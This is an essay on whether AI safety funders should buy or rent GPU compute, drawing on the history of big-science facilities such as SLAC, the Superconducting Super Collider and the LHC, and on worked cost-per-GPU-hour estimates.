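# Large research facilities as a precedent for spending on AI safety compute

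## Why funders of AI safety look to telescopes, accelerators and supercomputers

Physicists, astronomers and computational scientists have long bought their most expensive equipment jointly. A telescope, a particle accelerator or a supercomputer costs more than one university can justify, so governments and foundations pay for it, a permanent staff runs it, and researchers elsewhere apply to use it. AI safety research, the study of how AI systems come to do harm and how to prevent it, developed instead in small nonprofits, a few university groups and teams inside the companies that build the systems. But it also depends on expensive equipment, namely the graphics processors (GPUs) on which developers train and run most AI models. The field may soon have far more money than its organisations have ever handled. If that money grows faster than the number of researchers, funders will need to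 know whether they can usefully spend it on computing.

### Where the money may come from

Most of the prospective money comes from two AI companies. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured into a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation's first tax filing since then valued its stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year. Its giving has since sped up, and by early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The $1 billion is still only about 0.6% of the stake, and it is split between safety and other causes. The Foundation's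 three initial priority programmes are life sciences, "AI resilience", and civil society and philanthropy. Its resilience work includes AI model safety, meaning independent testing, industry standards and foundational research. The first $100 million in life sciences grants came in April, according to *Resilience in the age of AI* by Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads the resilience work.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) traces three streams of giving, all in stock. The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, and the company matches each share with up to three more. The seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their own equity, $112 billion at the offer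 price, though the company's prospectus describes these pledges as voluntary and revocable. Little of this is available yet, because most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days and the founders for up to 365, the Fund has announced no timetable, and the founders have not settled on recipients. The largest gift already under way that Canelakes lists is $200 million for research on AI and the labour market. For a funder planning for AI safety, the Anthropic money is a possibility for 2027 and later, of unknown size.

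Even so, the possible sums are large compared with what philanthropists have spent so far. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story carried by KSL, reports an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the valuations of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, or roughly $0.7 billion a year. "Deploying philanthropic capital is hard," Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific projects, says in the same story. He is worried about absorptive capacity, which is how much more money a field can spend before the extra money stops producing useful work.

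A funder with a large budget for AI safety could probably spend it faster on computing than on researchers. Suppose 1% of Ransohoff's figure, $370 million a year, went to AI safety. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year in total, the money would pay for about 1,200 researchers, but finding them and people able to supervise them would take years. If renting a GPU costs $3 an hour, the same money would keep about 14,000 GPUs running day and night, and the funder could probably sign the contracts within months. Both prices are assumptions, but no reasonable change to them would alter the contrast. Almost any sum could be spent on computing, though this doesn't show that the results would be worth having.

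### What safety researchers do with computing

Most safety research on language models starts with running one, so the memory a model needs sets the minimum cost. A model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) fills 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. A common type of GPU holds 80 gigabytes, so the researcher needs at least two. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, takes much more memory. Researchers use it, for instance, to plant a bad habit in a model and test whether a detection method finds it. The usual method requires about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer must store the parameters, the corrections to them and the running averages of those corrections. The total is 1.1 terabytes, which fills fourteen such GPUs before any working memory is counted. Other methods train only a small set of added parameters and need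 only a few GPUs.

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's outputs from the computation inside it. They record the internal signals while the model reads text, then train a second, simpler network to break those signals into recognisable parts. A model of the size above represents each token (a word or piece of a word) with about 8,000 numbers at every layer, so recording a single layer over a billion tokens produces about 16 terabytes of data. Evaluations, which test what a model can do or is inclined to do, can require thousands of runs.
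Running 500 tasks ten times each takes 5,000 runs, and a run in which the model works on its own with software tools may last for hours. If a company keeps its model's parameters private, evaluators can't run the model on their own GPUs, so they need compute credits, a prepaid right to use a provider's computers or models.

Automated research agents are AI systems that plan an experiment, write the code, run it and report the results. When they are used, spending on computing covers labour as well as the experiment. Ten times as many agents need ten times as much computing but no extra salaries, except for the people who check the output. This has no close counterpart in the history of telescopes, which considerably complicates the comparison.

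### Big science and its vocabulary

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, then director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, popularized the term "big science" in a 1961 article in *Science*. He compared the rockets, accelerators and reactors of his time to the pyramids and cathedrals, as monuments by which later ages would know the period. But he worried that the need for public support would lead scientists to court publicity, and that the need for managers would turn them into administrators. He also thought that scientists with plenty of money would spend it instead of thinking, because ordering another machine is easier than working out whether an experiment is worth doing. He proposed keeping big science in the national laboratories, away from the universities.

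Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, used "big science" differently in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He meant the size of science as a whole, which had grown gradually. The numbers of scientists and papers had doubled roughly every ten to fifteen years for about three centuries, and he argued that this growth had to level off. Price also estimated that the number of highly productive scientists rises only about as fast as the square root of the total. If that is even roughly right, a field must grow about fourfold to double its number of highly productive scientists, so a windfall spent on hiring would increase that number by a smaller proportion than it increases total staff.

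Weinberg's sense of "big science" is the useful one for a funder of equipment. He meant research organised around equipment too costly for one laboratory to own. The accounts for such research separate capital cost, the one-time cost of building or buying the equipment, from operating cost, the yearly cost of the staff, power, repairs and support that keep it usable. A researcher who rents a GPU pays for both in a single hourly price, which seldom includes anyone to help with the research.

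The two main ways to turn such equipment into results are the user facility and the production centre. A user facility is centrally run, and outside researchers apply for time on it, usually free of charge if they publish. Many of the accelerators that produce intense X-rays work this way. Successful applicants receive an allocation, which is a fixed amount of instrument or computer time, such as a number of nights on a telescope or GPU-hours. A production centre keeps the equipment for its own staff, who run it and release the data to everyone, as the large sequencing laboratories did for the human genome. In AI safety, a user facility would give a university group 50,000 GPU-hours for its own experiment, while a production centre might run the same set of evaluations on every new model and publish all the results.

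### The analogy as its advocates make it

The simplest argument is economic. *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, an essay on science funding, explains that public agencies and philanthropists have paid for large instruments because the upfront cost is high, each further use costs little, and no single institution would use the instrument enough to justify buying it. The essay adds, as a reason that appeals to donors in particular, that a grant for an instrument pays for the capacity to test many hypotheses, so the donor need not judge which of them is right. Its examples include Eric Schmidt's gifts towards new observatories and a new collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

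It is unclear how much of this applies to GPUs. Anyone with a credit card can rent a GPU by the hour, but no commercial supplier rents out time on a particle collider. Physicists have to share a collider because it cannot be split into smaller units. AI safety researchers face the same constraint only when an experiment needs thousands of linked GPUs at once, for example to train a large model from scratch and watch how some property develops.

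Others take CERN as their model. Chatham House, the London policy institute, examined the idea of a "CERN for AI" after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Supporters such as the computer scientist Gary Marcus hoped that an international laboratory could carry out safety research beyond the capacity of any one company or country. It could also supply shared benchmarks, auditing tools and datasets for assessing harm, which companies have little reason to pay for. Such a laboratory would need its own data centres and staff, and studying the most advanced models would require privileged access to them and their training data. Chatham House expected a computing centre to have the advantage of growing in modules, whereas the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator, occupied more than 10,000 scientists and engineers over a decade. Chatham House also cautioned that companies might capture the institution,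 that safety researchers might end up too far from the laboratories where the models are built, and that many harms of AI appear only when people put a system to a particular use.

The most ambitious proposal comes from Pierre Baldi of the University of California, Irvine, in *The Need for New "AI Telescopes"*. He argues that universities' main problem is computing power, and that clusters with budgets of $10 million to $100 million would be at least ten times too small. He proposes building the largest data and computing centre on Earth, with a permanent staff and thousands of participating academic laboratories. His benchmark is the James Webb Space Telescope, which has a lifetime cost of about $10 billion.

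Company spending has since outgrown that comparison. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with some $70 billion due within twelve months. GPUs costing as much as the Webb telescope would equal about one seventh of that $70 billion. Philanthropists could not match the companies even if they spent everything, so the case for buying computing has to rest on experiments that need less than the largest machines. Baldi also argues that, at worst, most of the budget would flow into the economy through hardware purchases and jobs, which a government might accept as a consolation but a donor who wants safer AI has no reason to.

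Some AI safety advocates care as much about how a big project starts as about the machine it builds. They contrast top-down projects such as the Manhattan Project, where a government sets a narrow goal and recruits people to pursue it, with bottom-up ones such as CERN and the great telescopes, where scientists pool their resources and then ask for public money. They prefer bottom-up projects because these leave room for several theories of what could go wrong with AI, and they would start with small interdisciplinary collaborations and let a larger one grow out of them. By their own account, the field so far lacks shared infrastructure, a unifying aim and an agreed scientific foundation, of which money can buy only the first.

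### Whether the field lacks machines

That admission raises the main doubt about the comparison, which is that safety research may not have a backlog of good proposals. *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* points out that astronomers and particle physicists already have more hypotheses than they can test. Exercises such as astronomy's decadal survey exist to choose among them. A new instrument is a fairly safe purchase in these fields because the proposals that just missed the cut are often nearly as good as those that made it. If safety research instead lacks ideas about what to test, or people who can design informative experiments, extra GPU-hours will go to weaker experiments or to larger versions of old ones, and Weinberg's complaint will apply in full.

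A donor's data centre may also lack access to the models researchers need. Business Today (2026) reports OpenAI's view that the leading developers are uniquely placed to do research that depends on large-scale computing and advanced models, while outside teams can explore ideas that fit no company's plans. OpenAI has an interest in that division of labour, but part of its view is hard to dispute, because funding a data centre does not give a donor access to a company's private models. Chatham House notes that interpretability may not require the latest models, and researchers can do much of it on models whose parameters are public. Evaluating a newly released private model, however, requires access to that model.

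Some evidence from outside safety research points the other way. *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* cites a finding by Boudou and McKeon that additional public computing lets researchers take up newer and less popular topics and broaden their projects. More computing may therefore help researchers find some of the ideas that seemed to be missing. However, the finding concerns what people chose to study and doesn't show whether they learned anything important.

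The essay goes further and argues that as AI makes hypotheses easier to produce, the capacity to test them becomes scarce in every science, and other experimental fields come to resemble astronomy. This argument has some force for AI safety, because the subject of the experiment is a program and much of the testing consists of running it. Research agents could in principle fill the missing queue of experiments and work through it on the same GPUs. But some of the checking requires judgement. Whether a test for deception measures deception depends on the test's design, and running a badly designed test more times will not settle the question. More agents would add to the work waiting for the same few people who make these judgements.

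Because GPUs can be rented, a funder can get some evidence of whether safety researchers are short of computing before buying any equipment. It can offer research groups grants of a million dollars in cash and see how they divide the money between salaries and computing. This is more informative than requests for free machine time, which almost anyone will make. A group that is short of GPUs will rent them, so if most groups hire instead, a lack of equipment is probably not what holds them back. The test fails for very large experiments. Renting three thousand linked GPUs for a month, at $3 per GPU-hour, costs about $6.5 million, far more than the whole grant. If safety researchers have experiments of that size planned and ready to run, they are in much the same position as astronomers without a telescope.

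## Choosing, building and running an expensive instrument

If safety researchers had experiments waiting for a large machine, someone would have to choose the machine, pay for it, and keep paying to run it. Astronomers and physicists have developed procedures for each step, but they have also had failures, one of which cost about two billion dollars.

### Ranking projects before asking for money

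American astronomers rank their projects about every ten years in the decadal survey. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, appoint a committee, and astronomers send it papers arguing for particular questions and instruments. Specialist panels sort the papers. An outside contractor estimates the cost of the leading candidates, because people promoting a telescope tend to underestimate its cost. The committee then publishes one set of priorities, which NASA, the National Science Foundation and Congress treat as the field's agreed request. The 2021 survey ranked a large space telescope first among new space missions, at an estimated $11 billion.

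Particle physicists choose projects in two stages. In the first, called Snowmass, the whole field spends a year or more setting out what it would like to do. The Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel, or P5, then chooses among the proposals under budget limits set by the funding agencies, and must say what it would drop if less money were available. *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* points out that outsiders know little about how such exercises work.

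Agreement among scientists helps them win funding because lawmakers can't judge one telescope against another, and scientists who lobby separately undercut each other. But agreement doesn't guarantee money. P5's 2023 report gave high priority to CMB-S4, a set of telescopes for studying the afterglow of the Big Bang. The next year the National Science Foundation declined to move the project into its design stage because the agency first had to repair its ageing South Pole station.

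A project that wins support goes through staged approval. The US Department of Energy (DOE), which builds most American accelerators, makes five "critical decisions". It first accepts that there is a need, then chooses an approach and a rough cost range. Third, it sets the scope, cost and schedule it will judge the project by. Fourth, it approves construction, and fifth, it approves the start of operations. Design costs far less than construction, so the department can still cancel a project cheaply in the early stages. The whole sequence often takes a decade.

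No funder could buy GPUs that way, because the hardware it specified would be obsolete before the third decision. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* puts a next-generation rack (a cabinet of linked GPUs) at up to $8.8 million, against about $5 million for the current one. A funder can get the same protection by buying a few racks and seeing how much researchers use them before deciding whether to buy more. The ranking exercise transfers more easily. It costs little, and it would show the funder whether safety researchers have enough experiments that need a large machine before it buys one.

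### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) was to be a ring about 87 kilometres around, under farmland south of Dallas. It would have collided protons at an energy of 40 trillion electronvolts, nearly three times that of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), according to *Tunnel Visions*, a history of the project by Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb. Physicists wanted it mainly to find the Higgs boson, which CERN detected in 2012. President Reagan approved the machine in 1987, and its early cost estimate was $4.4 billion.

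The estimate soon rose. In 1989, shortly after President Bush signed that year's funding into law, the *Washington Post* reported technical problems that could add 30% to the cost, according to *Looking Back* (1993), an appraisal from the American Institute of Physics. The laboratory redesigned the magnets to hold the beam more steadily, and the official estimate rose to $8.25 billion. The final estimate was about $11 billion, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *America and the International Future of Science*. By then DOE and the state of Texas had spent about $2 billion and completed about a fifth of the project, including some 22 kilometres of tunnel. At that rate the whole project would have cost about $10 billion, so the late estimates were probably close and the first was far too low.

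The plan for the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) also relied on $2.6 billion from outside the federal government, according to Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was*. Texas promised $900 million of this and had paid $400 million. Foreign governments were expected to contribute the other $1.7 billion but gave hardly any of it. Congress had to approve the federal share every year. The House of Representatives voted to stop the project in 1992, but the Senate saved it. In October 1993 the House voted against it again, and Congress cancelled the project.

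Historians agree on these events but disagree about which of them mattered. Michael Riordan, a physicist and historian who has written about the project for decades, has changed his emphasis. *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (Riordan, 2000) paid special attention to the end of the Cold War, which made cutting the budget deficit more urgent and changed what politicians wanted from science. *A bridge too far* (Riordan, 2016) counted at least a dozen good explanations and put three first: the overruns, the lack of foreign money and the end of the Cold War. But he now thought the machine had simply been too large and that a smaller proton collider would have been much more achievable, a view that gave the paper its title.

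The end of the Cold War can't fully explain the cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider, because the same House voted in 1993, by a margin of one, to keep the International Space Station, which had also overrun its budget. Cost overruns can't fully explain it either, because the LHC survived severe early problems of its own. CERN built the LHC for $4.75 billion in a tunnel it already owned, and funded it through its member states' treaty contributions, so no single parliament could end the project. The comparison with the LHC supports Riordan's later view, although a smaller American machine would still have needed a yearly vote.

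The effect of bad management is harder to judge. According to *Scientific American*, the project never fully installed a system for tracking cost and schedule, which hid large overruns. Riordan told the magazine that DOE did not trust particle physicists to manage a project this large, and that the department was partly right. Better tracking would have revealed the true cost sooner, which might have saved the project or led to its cancellation before as much money was spent.

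Other physicists opposed the SSC as well. According to Physics World, condensed-matter physicists, who study solids and liquids, threatened in 1990 to leave the American Physical Society over its support for the collider. The particle physicists had agreed among themselves, but they were asking for money that other physicists also wanted. Cancelling the collider didn't obviously help the rest of physics, and it hurt particle physicists for a long time. In Inside Science's *Superconducting Super Collider* (2017), Riordan describes American funding for high-energy physics as flat or declining ever since.

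A safety funder is unlikely to lose everything on an unfinished GPU cluster because, unlike an unfinished collider, it still works, and its owner can sell it. A more realistic danger is relying on funding that may not arrive, as the SSC did with partners who had not signed. A cluster has the same weakness if its running costs depend on next year's donations or on gifts of stock that the donors may revoke.

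### Paying to keep it running

The LHC costs about $1 billion a year to operate, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. After five years, CERN had therefore spent more on running the machine than on building it, and over twenty years it would spend about four times as much on running it as on building it.

Telescopes are similar on a smaller scale. The Atacama Large Millimeter/submillimeter Array (ALMA), a group of 66 radio dishes in the Chilean desert, cost $1.4 billion to build. A reasonable assumption is that operating it costs a tenth of that each year, or $140 million, though this is a planning figure and not the observatory's own. Instruments also need further capital as they age. The X-ray laser at SLAC, a DOE laboratory in California, cost about $460 million, and in 2016 DOE approved an upgrade planned to cost $1 billion.

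Construction and operation compete for the same money. The DOE Office of Science (2026) divided its $1.235 billion for high-energy physics that year almost equally among research ($430.6 million), running facilities ($392.1 million) and building projects ($412.4 million). For the next year, the office's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* proposes raising funding for the two big construction projects in high-energy physics from $374 million to $410 million and cutting the line that covers research, operations and smaller equipment from $861 million to $710 million. The cuts may not happen, because a House committee has since passed a bill with $8.53 billion for the whole Office of Science, against the $7.14 billion requested, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Wright to discuss DOE budget with House Science, Space and Technology committee* (2026).

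DOE's budget documents typically quantify this squeeze by giving the hours each facility would run under the proposed budget as a percentage of what the department considers optimal (Congressional Research Service, *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science*, 2024). The Energy Sciences Coalition (2025), a group of universities, companies and scientific societies, put the figure at 88% across 28 facilities under the funding that Congress was considering for fiscal 2026. The coalition wanted another $113 million to reach about 91% and pay for critical maintenance.

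The coalition was lobbying for that money, and it doesn't explain how it averaged facilities as different as a reactor and a supercomputer. But its figure is consistent with the department's own plans. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2026) reports that the 2027 request would cut operating money by $76 million, and that DOE projects 14,800 fewer users at facilities that more than 40,000 researchers rely on. One of those facilities, which measures the atmosphere, would close, according to AIP.

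A government can easily choose to run a facility for only part of the available time because nobody is billed for the unused hours, but the equipment still loses value during them.

### The cost of a used hour

The same formula prices an hour on any of these machines:

cost per used hour = (K/L + O) / (H × u)

K is the capital cost and L is the instrument's life in years, so K/L is the capital cost per year. O is the yearly operating cost. H is the number of hours in a year, and u is utilisation, the share of those hours that people use.

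If ALMA lasts thirty years, each year uses up $47 million of capital, on top of $140 million in operating costs. Radio astronomers can observe day and night, but bad weather, maintenance and testing take up much of the time, so let u be one half, or 4,380 hours a year. Dividing the annual total by those hours gives about $43,000 an hour. If the telescope lasted only fifteen years, the hourly cost would rise by a quarter, to about $53,000. Halving the operating cost instead would lower it to about $27,000. Operation accounts for three quarters of the cost, so an error in the assumed running cost matters more than an error in the telescope's life.

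GPUs reverse those proportions. Nvidia's current large system, the GB300 NVL72, is a rack of 72 GPUs that work as one machine. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), a newsletter article on the site of the venture capital firm Wing, takes its prices from recent purchase orders. A small buyer pays just under $5 million for a rack, or $5.68 million including installation and connection. Space, power and cooling in someone else's data centre add about $318,000 a year per rack. Fourteen racks hold 1,008 GPUs, so K is $79.5 million and O is $4.5 million. H is now measured in GPU-hours and comes to 8.8 million a year. With a five-year life and 80% utilisation, the formula gives $2.88 per used GPU-hour, of which capital accounts for 78%.

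Life and utilisation change that price a great deal (dollars per used GPU-hour):

| Years of life | 40% used | 60% used | 80% used | 90% used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.77 | 5.84 | 4.38 | 3.90 |
| 5 | 5.76 | 3.84 | 2.88 | 2.56 |
| 7 | 4.48 | 2.98 | 2.24 | 1.99 |

These prices are incomplete because Data Gravity excludes storage, the switches that join one rack to another, and any building. If we assume that storage and switches add 15% to the capital cost and that ten engineers cost $300,000 each, the five-year price at 80% rises from $2.88 to about $3.65. A funder that built its own facility would pay much more at the start. The brokerage Bernstein estimates in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) that the physical infrastructure for a rack of the previous model costs $2.5 million, though a building outlasts several generations of chips.

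Dividing K by L also ignores the return a foundation could have earned by investing the money. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, accounts for this in its cost model by charging 24% of the purchase price of servers and networking every year. Applying that rate to the fuller bill for the fourteen racks gives about $4.15 per used hour.

For operators of very large data centres, upfront costs are even higher relative to running costs. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its annual operating cost is therefore 2.4% of its capital cost, compared with 21% for the LHC.

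Underfunding operations therefore wastes more at a GPU cluster than at a telescope. Suppose both lose 12% of their running money and 12% of their used hours. The capital charge stays the same but is spread over fewer hours, so ALMA's cost per hour rises by about 3% and the cluster's by about 11%. Engineers are the cheapest protection against losing used hours. If leaving out the ten engineers let utilisation slip from 80% to 60%, the funder would save $3 million a year but pay $3.84 for each used hour instead of $3.31.

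### How fast GPUs age

An operator can measure and improve utilisation, but can only guess how long the hardware will remain useful, because that depends on the market. Large cloud companies write off AI servers over four to six years. In Epoch AI's analysis, a gigawatt data centre costs about $13 billion a year if the hardware lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

A GPU usually reaches the end of its useful life before it wears out, when newer hardware can do the same work for less than the old machine's running costs. Hosting a GB300 rack costs about $0.50 per GPU-hour, so it is worth running as long as equivalent work would cost more than that elsewhere. By this standard, GPUs can last a long time. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), a survey of posted prices, still lists the V100, a chip from 2017, at $0.99 an hour. Older chips have lost value, though. The median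 rental price for chips released before 2020 fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026.

Rental prices for newer chips have risen. A one-year contract for an H100, the standard GPU of 2023, cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Months earlier, investors had criticised companies for assuming that GPUs would last six years. Customers then began renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years before, in some cases until 2028. SemiAnalysis sells price data and arranges some rentals, but others also report rising prices.

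In October 2026 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published figures on GPU rents since January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives the rises as 160% for the H200, an H100 with more memory, and 35% for the H100. The Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives the rises as 143% and 54% from the same data, but those percentages seem to compare actual rents with the rents that steady depreciation would predict, not with January's rents.

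A machine can become useless to a researcher while others will still pay to rent it, because its memory limits the size of the models it can run. Each GB300 GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to hold a model with 70 billion parameters, and four are about enough to fine-tune that model by the usual method. The largest V100 has 32 gigabytes, so just running the same model would take five of them. If the open models that safety researchers study keep growing, a funder should plan on a shorter useful life than the rental market suggests, or expect to move older machines to smaller experiments.

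### Owning against renting

Renting GPUs is expensive in late 2026. The B300 is the GB300's GPU in a smaller server, and Sarı gives its median price as $9.32 an hour on demand and $5.02 reserved (under a fixed-term contract). SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* estimates that a very large operator can own one for $2.26 an hour. For the H100, the figures are $3.92 on demand, $3.26 reserved and $1.17 owned. Part of the difference between rent and cost pays for service and risk, and in a shortage part of it is profit.

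Posted GPU prices are only a rough guide because they vary with the provider, the service and the contract. Sarı found the H200 listed at $2.09 to $13.78. This variation is why S&P Global Energy, a company that reports commodity prices, has begun publishing daily assessments for four GPU models.

To compare fairly, a funder has to count idle hours, because owners and reservation holders pay for them and on-demand customers do not. Including the assumed storage and staff, the fourteen racks cost $2.92 an hour whether or not anyone uses them. On-demand rental at $9.32 is therefore cheaper only if researchers would use the cluster less than 31% of the time. A single group working in bursts before deadlines might well fall below that. Many groups sharing a cluster would probably stay above it, although they would have to queue at busy times.

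Owning is cheaper than a reservation at $5.02 if the machines last more than about two and a half years and the rent stays the same. But if the funder could sign a new one-year reservation each year, and the price fell by more than about 27% annually, renting would be cheaper over five years. Renting would also let the funder move to better chips during that time. The choice therefore depends largely on a forecast of GPU prices, and at the end of 2025 professional forecasters mostly expected the H100's price to fall.

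Some years before the shortage, AI safety researchers discussed setting up a shared cluster, and an experienced commenter advised against it. He thought renting was always a much better choice than buying for people who work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI models. Large cloud companies are better than safety researchers at running machines, he argued, and a cluster loses value from the day it arrives. He pointed out that Google was already lending researchers its own AI chips for free, but that many people could not use them because they could not pay the other charges on the account, which came to less than $500 a month. Paying those charges would give access to chip time worth more than $50,000 a month.

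That last point still holds, because a funder should look for small obstacles before buying anything large. But the case against ownership has weakened in one respect, because it assumed that anyone with money could rent, and in early 2026 this stopped being true. SemiAnalysis found on-demand GPUs of every type sold out in March, and when it looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. In November, by Sarı's count, providers marked only 30% of H100 listings and 10% of B300 listings as available.

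The researchers who favoured a cluster had worried that a lending scheme run as charity could close at any time, and thought a shared cluster would be safer in the long run. The commenter answered that if the scheme did close, the researchers would be no worse off than before and could pay normal prices. Those prices can change quickly. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its H100 rate from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October 2026. At those rates, a million-dollar grant would have bought about 260,000 GPU-hours in September and about 222,000 in October. The price of Amazon's prepaid blocks of H100 time rose from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

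A funder can fix both the price and the supply of compute by reserving machines instead of buying them, but it then takes on much of an owner's risk. Large providers want contracts of at least a year and prefer two or three, and SemiAnalysis reports that some customers now pay more than 20% in advance. If the researchers turn out not to need the machines, the funder still owes the rent and has no machines to sell.

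Security is sometimes a reason to own a cluster rather than rent one. A team that deliberately trains models to deceive, or that stores a company's unreleased model parameters, may want machines that no other customer can use. But security depends on the staff who maintain it, and a small nonprofit is unlikely to guard a cluster better than a large cloud company does. Renting whole machines for exclusive use meets many of the same needs. Ownership has the clearest advantage when a model's developer insists on a facility it can inspect, or on machines with no outside connection.

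The most ambitious proposal for owning chips is *Just Compute*, a forum post that suggests a nonprofit raise billions of dollars, buy advanced chips and share them among researchers working for public benefit. A reader asked why one organisation should both run a data centre and judge grant applications, and why researchers would prefer time on its machines to cash. One answer was that GPU-hours might be underpriced. If AI systems soon do valuable research, an hour of computing will be worth far more, and a charity that owns chips will gain. A charity that holds cloud credits will not, because credits are worth a fixed amount of money.

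The price rises of 2026 fit that prediction, although a shortage would explain them equally well. The argument for buying chips is weakest for the donors most likely to pay. Someone whose fortune is in Anthropic shares already gains when demand for AI grows, and can probably still afford GPUs in the years when they become more expensive. Buying chips would increase that donor's existing bet on AI demand.

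The proposal's other argument was that buying chips would slow the leading AI companies by leaving fewer for them. The effect would be tiny at any scale a charity could manage. SemiAnalysis describes single contracts for 24,000 to 48,000 GPUs, roughly 24 to 48 times the size of a 1,008-GPU cluster. The proposer eventually conceded that operating a data centre was "likely way too much overhead". That objection applies less to buying racks and paying an existing data centre to house them, the arrangement on which the $318,000-a-year figure is based. The owner would still need engineers to keep the machines in use.

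## Free access by proposal at accelerators and light sources

American particle physicists adopted open access partly because politicians wanted it. In 1957 physicists at Stanford University asked the federal government to pay for a two-mile accelerator. The congressional committee responsible questioned whether so much public money should go to a private university, and the accelerator became a national laboratory, SLAC, which outside physicists could apply to use. *The Parasites* (Hallonsten, 2015), a history of X-ray research at SLAC, reports that Robert Hofstadter, who had first proposed the machine, wanted to keep it for Stanford's physicists and left the project. By 1972 SLAC routinely let qualified outsiders use its beams free of charge.

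### How X-ray users moved in

Chemists, biologists and materials scientists came to SLAC to use synchrotron radiation, the ultraviolet light and X-rays that fast electrons give off when magnets bend their path around a ring. Herman Winick, who led the technical design of Stanford's first X-ray facility, compares this to "mud flying off a spinning tire" in The Stanford Daily's *SLAC marks 40 years of X-ray research* (2013). Particle physicists regarded the radiation as a nuisance because the electrons lose energy by emitting it, which makes high-energy collisions harder to reach.

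In 1972 SLAC finished SPEAR, a ring built to collide electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts. Four years earlier, William Spicer, a Stanford engineering professor, had asked SLAC's director about using the radiation the ring would give off. The builders agreed to add a pipe to let it out, provided the work cost no more than a few thousand dollars. The X-rays were up to about 100,000 times as intense as those from an ordinary X-ray tube, according to SLAC Beam Line's *Synchrotron Radiation Research* (1977). Peter Eisenberger of Bell Labs had run the most powerful tube he could buy day and night for ten days to get one poor measurement of how the atoms in a sample were arranged. At SPEAR he got a much better one in 20 minutes.

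In 1973, the National Science Foundation (NSF) chose Stanford's plan over Harvard's. Harvard wanted more than $4 million over three years to turn an accelerator it was about to lose into a dedicated X-ray source. Stanford had asked for about $500,000 over two years to attach a small facility to SPEAR, a ring that another agency was already paying to run. A SLAC study had also recommended caution, advising the laboratory to expand the facility only after users had shown that they needed more.

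Stanford's rules of November 1972 contained most of the modern system. Outside researchers would pay nothing, a committee of external experts would judge proposals on scientific merit and technical feasibility, and the facility's director would make the final decision. The number of people doing experiments grew from 4 in May 1974 to 200 in January 1977. Several experiments could draw X-rays from the SPEAR ring at once, so it could serve more people without running longer. Hallonsten's figures, taken from the facility's reports, work out at 1.8 shifts of experiments for every shift the ring ran in spring 1974 and 5.4 in the first half of 1978.

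The weakness of the arrangement was that particle physicists decided how to run SPEAR. In November 1974 they discovered a new particle while running the ring at half its maximum energy, which was too low to produce X-rays, and they kept the ring near that energy to study the particle. Three of the five X-ray stations became almost useless, and by 1977 the facility could not give time even to its highest-ranked X-ray proposals. The X-ray users had agreed not to interfere with particle physics, so they could only wait for the few shifts that SLAC set aside for them. They got half of the ring's time in 1979 and all of it in 1990.

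An AI safety group that borrows idle GPUs from a company is in a similar position to Stanford's X-ray users. Borrowing is a cheap way to find out whether researchers will use a machine, as it was for the NSF. But the company will probably want its GPUs back when it is busiest, which may be just before it releases a model that safety researchers want to test. A funder could reduce this risk by asking for a written guarantee of a minimum number of hours, which the X-ray users did not have.

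Teams from Bell Labs, Xerox, several universities and a naval laboratory built and maintained experimental stations at the Stanford facility in return for guaranteed time. People who worked there recall that these teams contributed at least as much in equipment and labour as the NSF did in grants, although nobody can now check this.

In the late 1970s and 1980s, laboratories began building rings solely for X-rays, now called light sources, and X-ray research largely stopped depending on particle physics. DOE runs five light sources: four rings and SLAC's X-ray laser. *Number of Users*, an archived table, lists about 6,000 users in total for the four ring sources operating in 2000 and about 8,500 in 2008.

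### From proposal to publication

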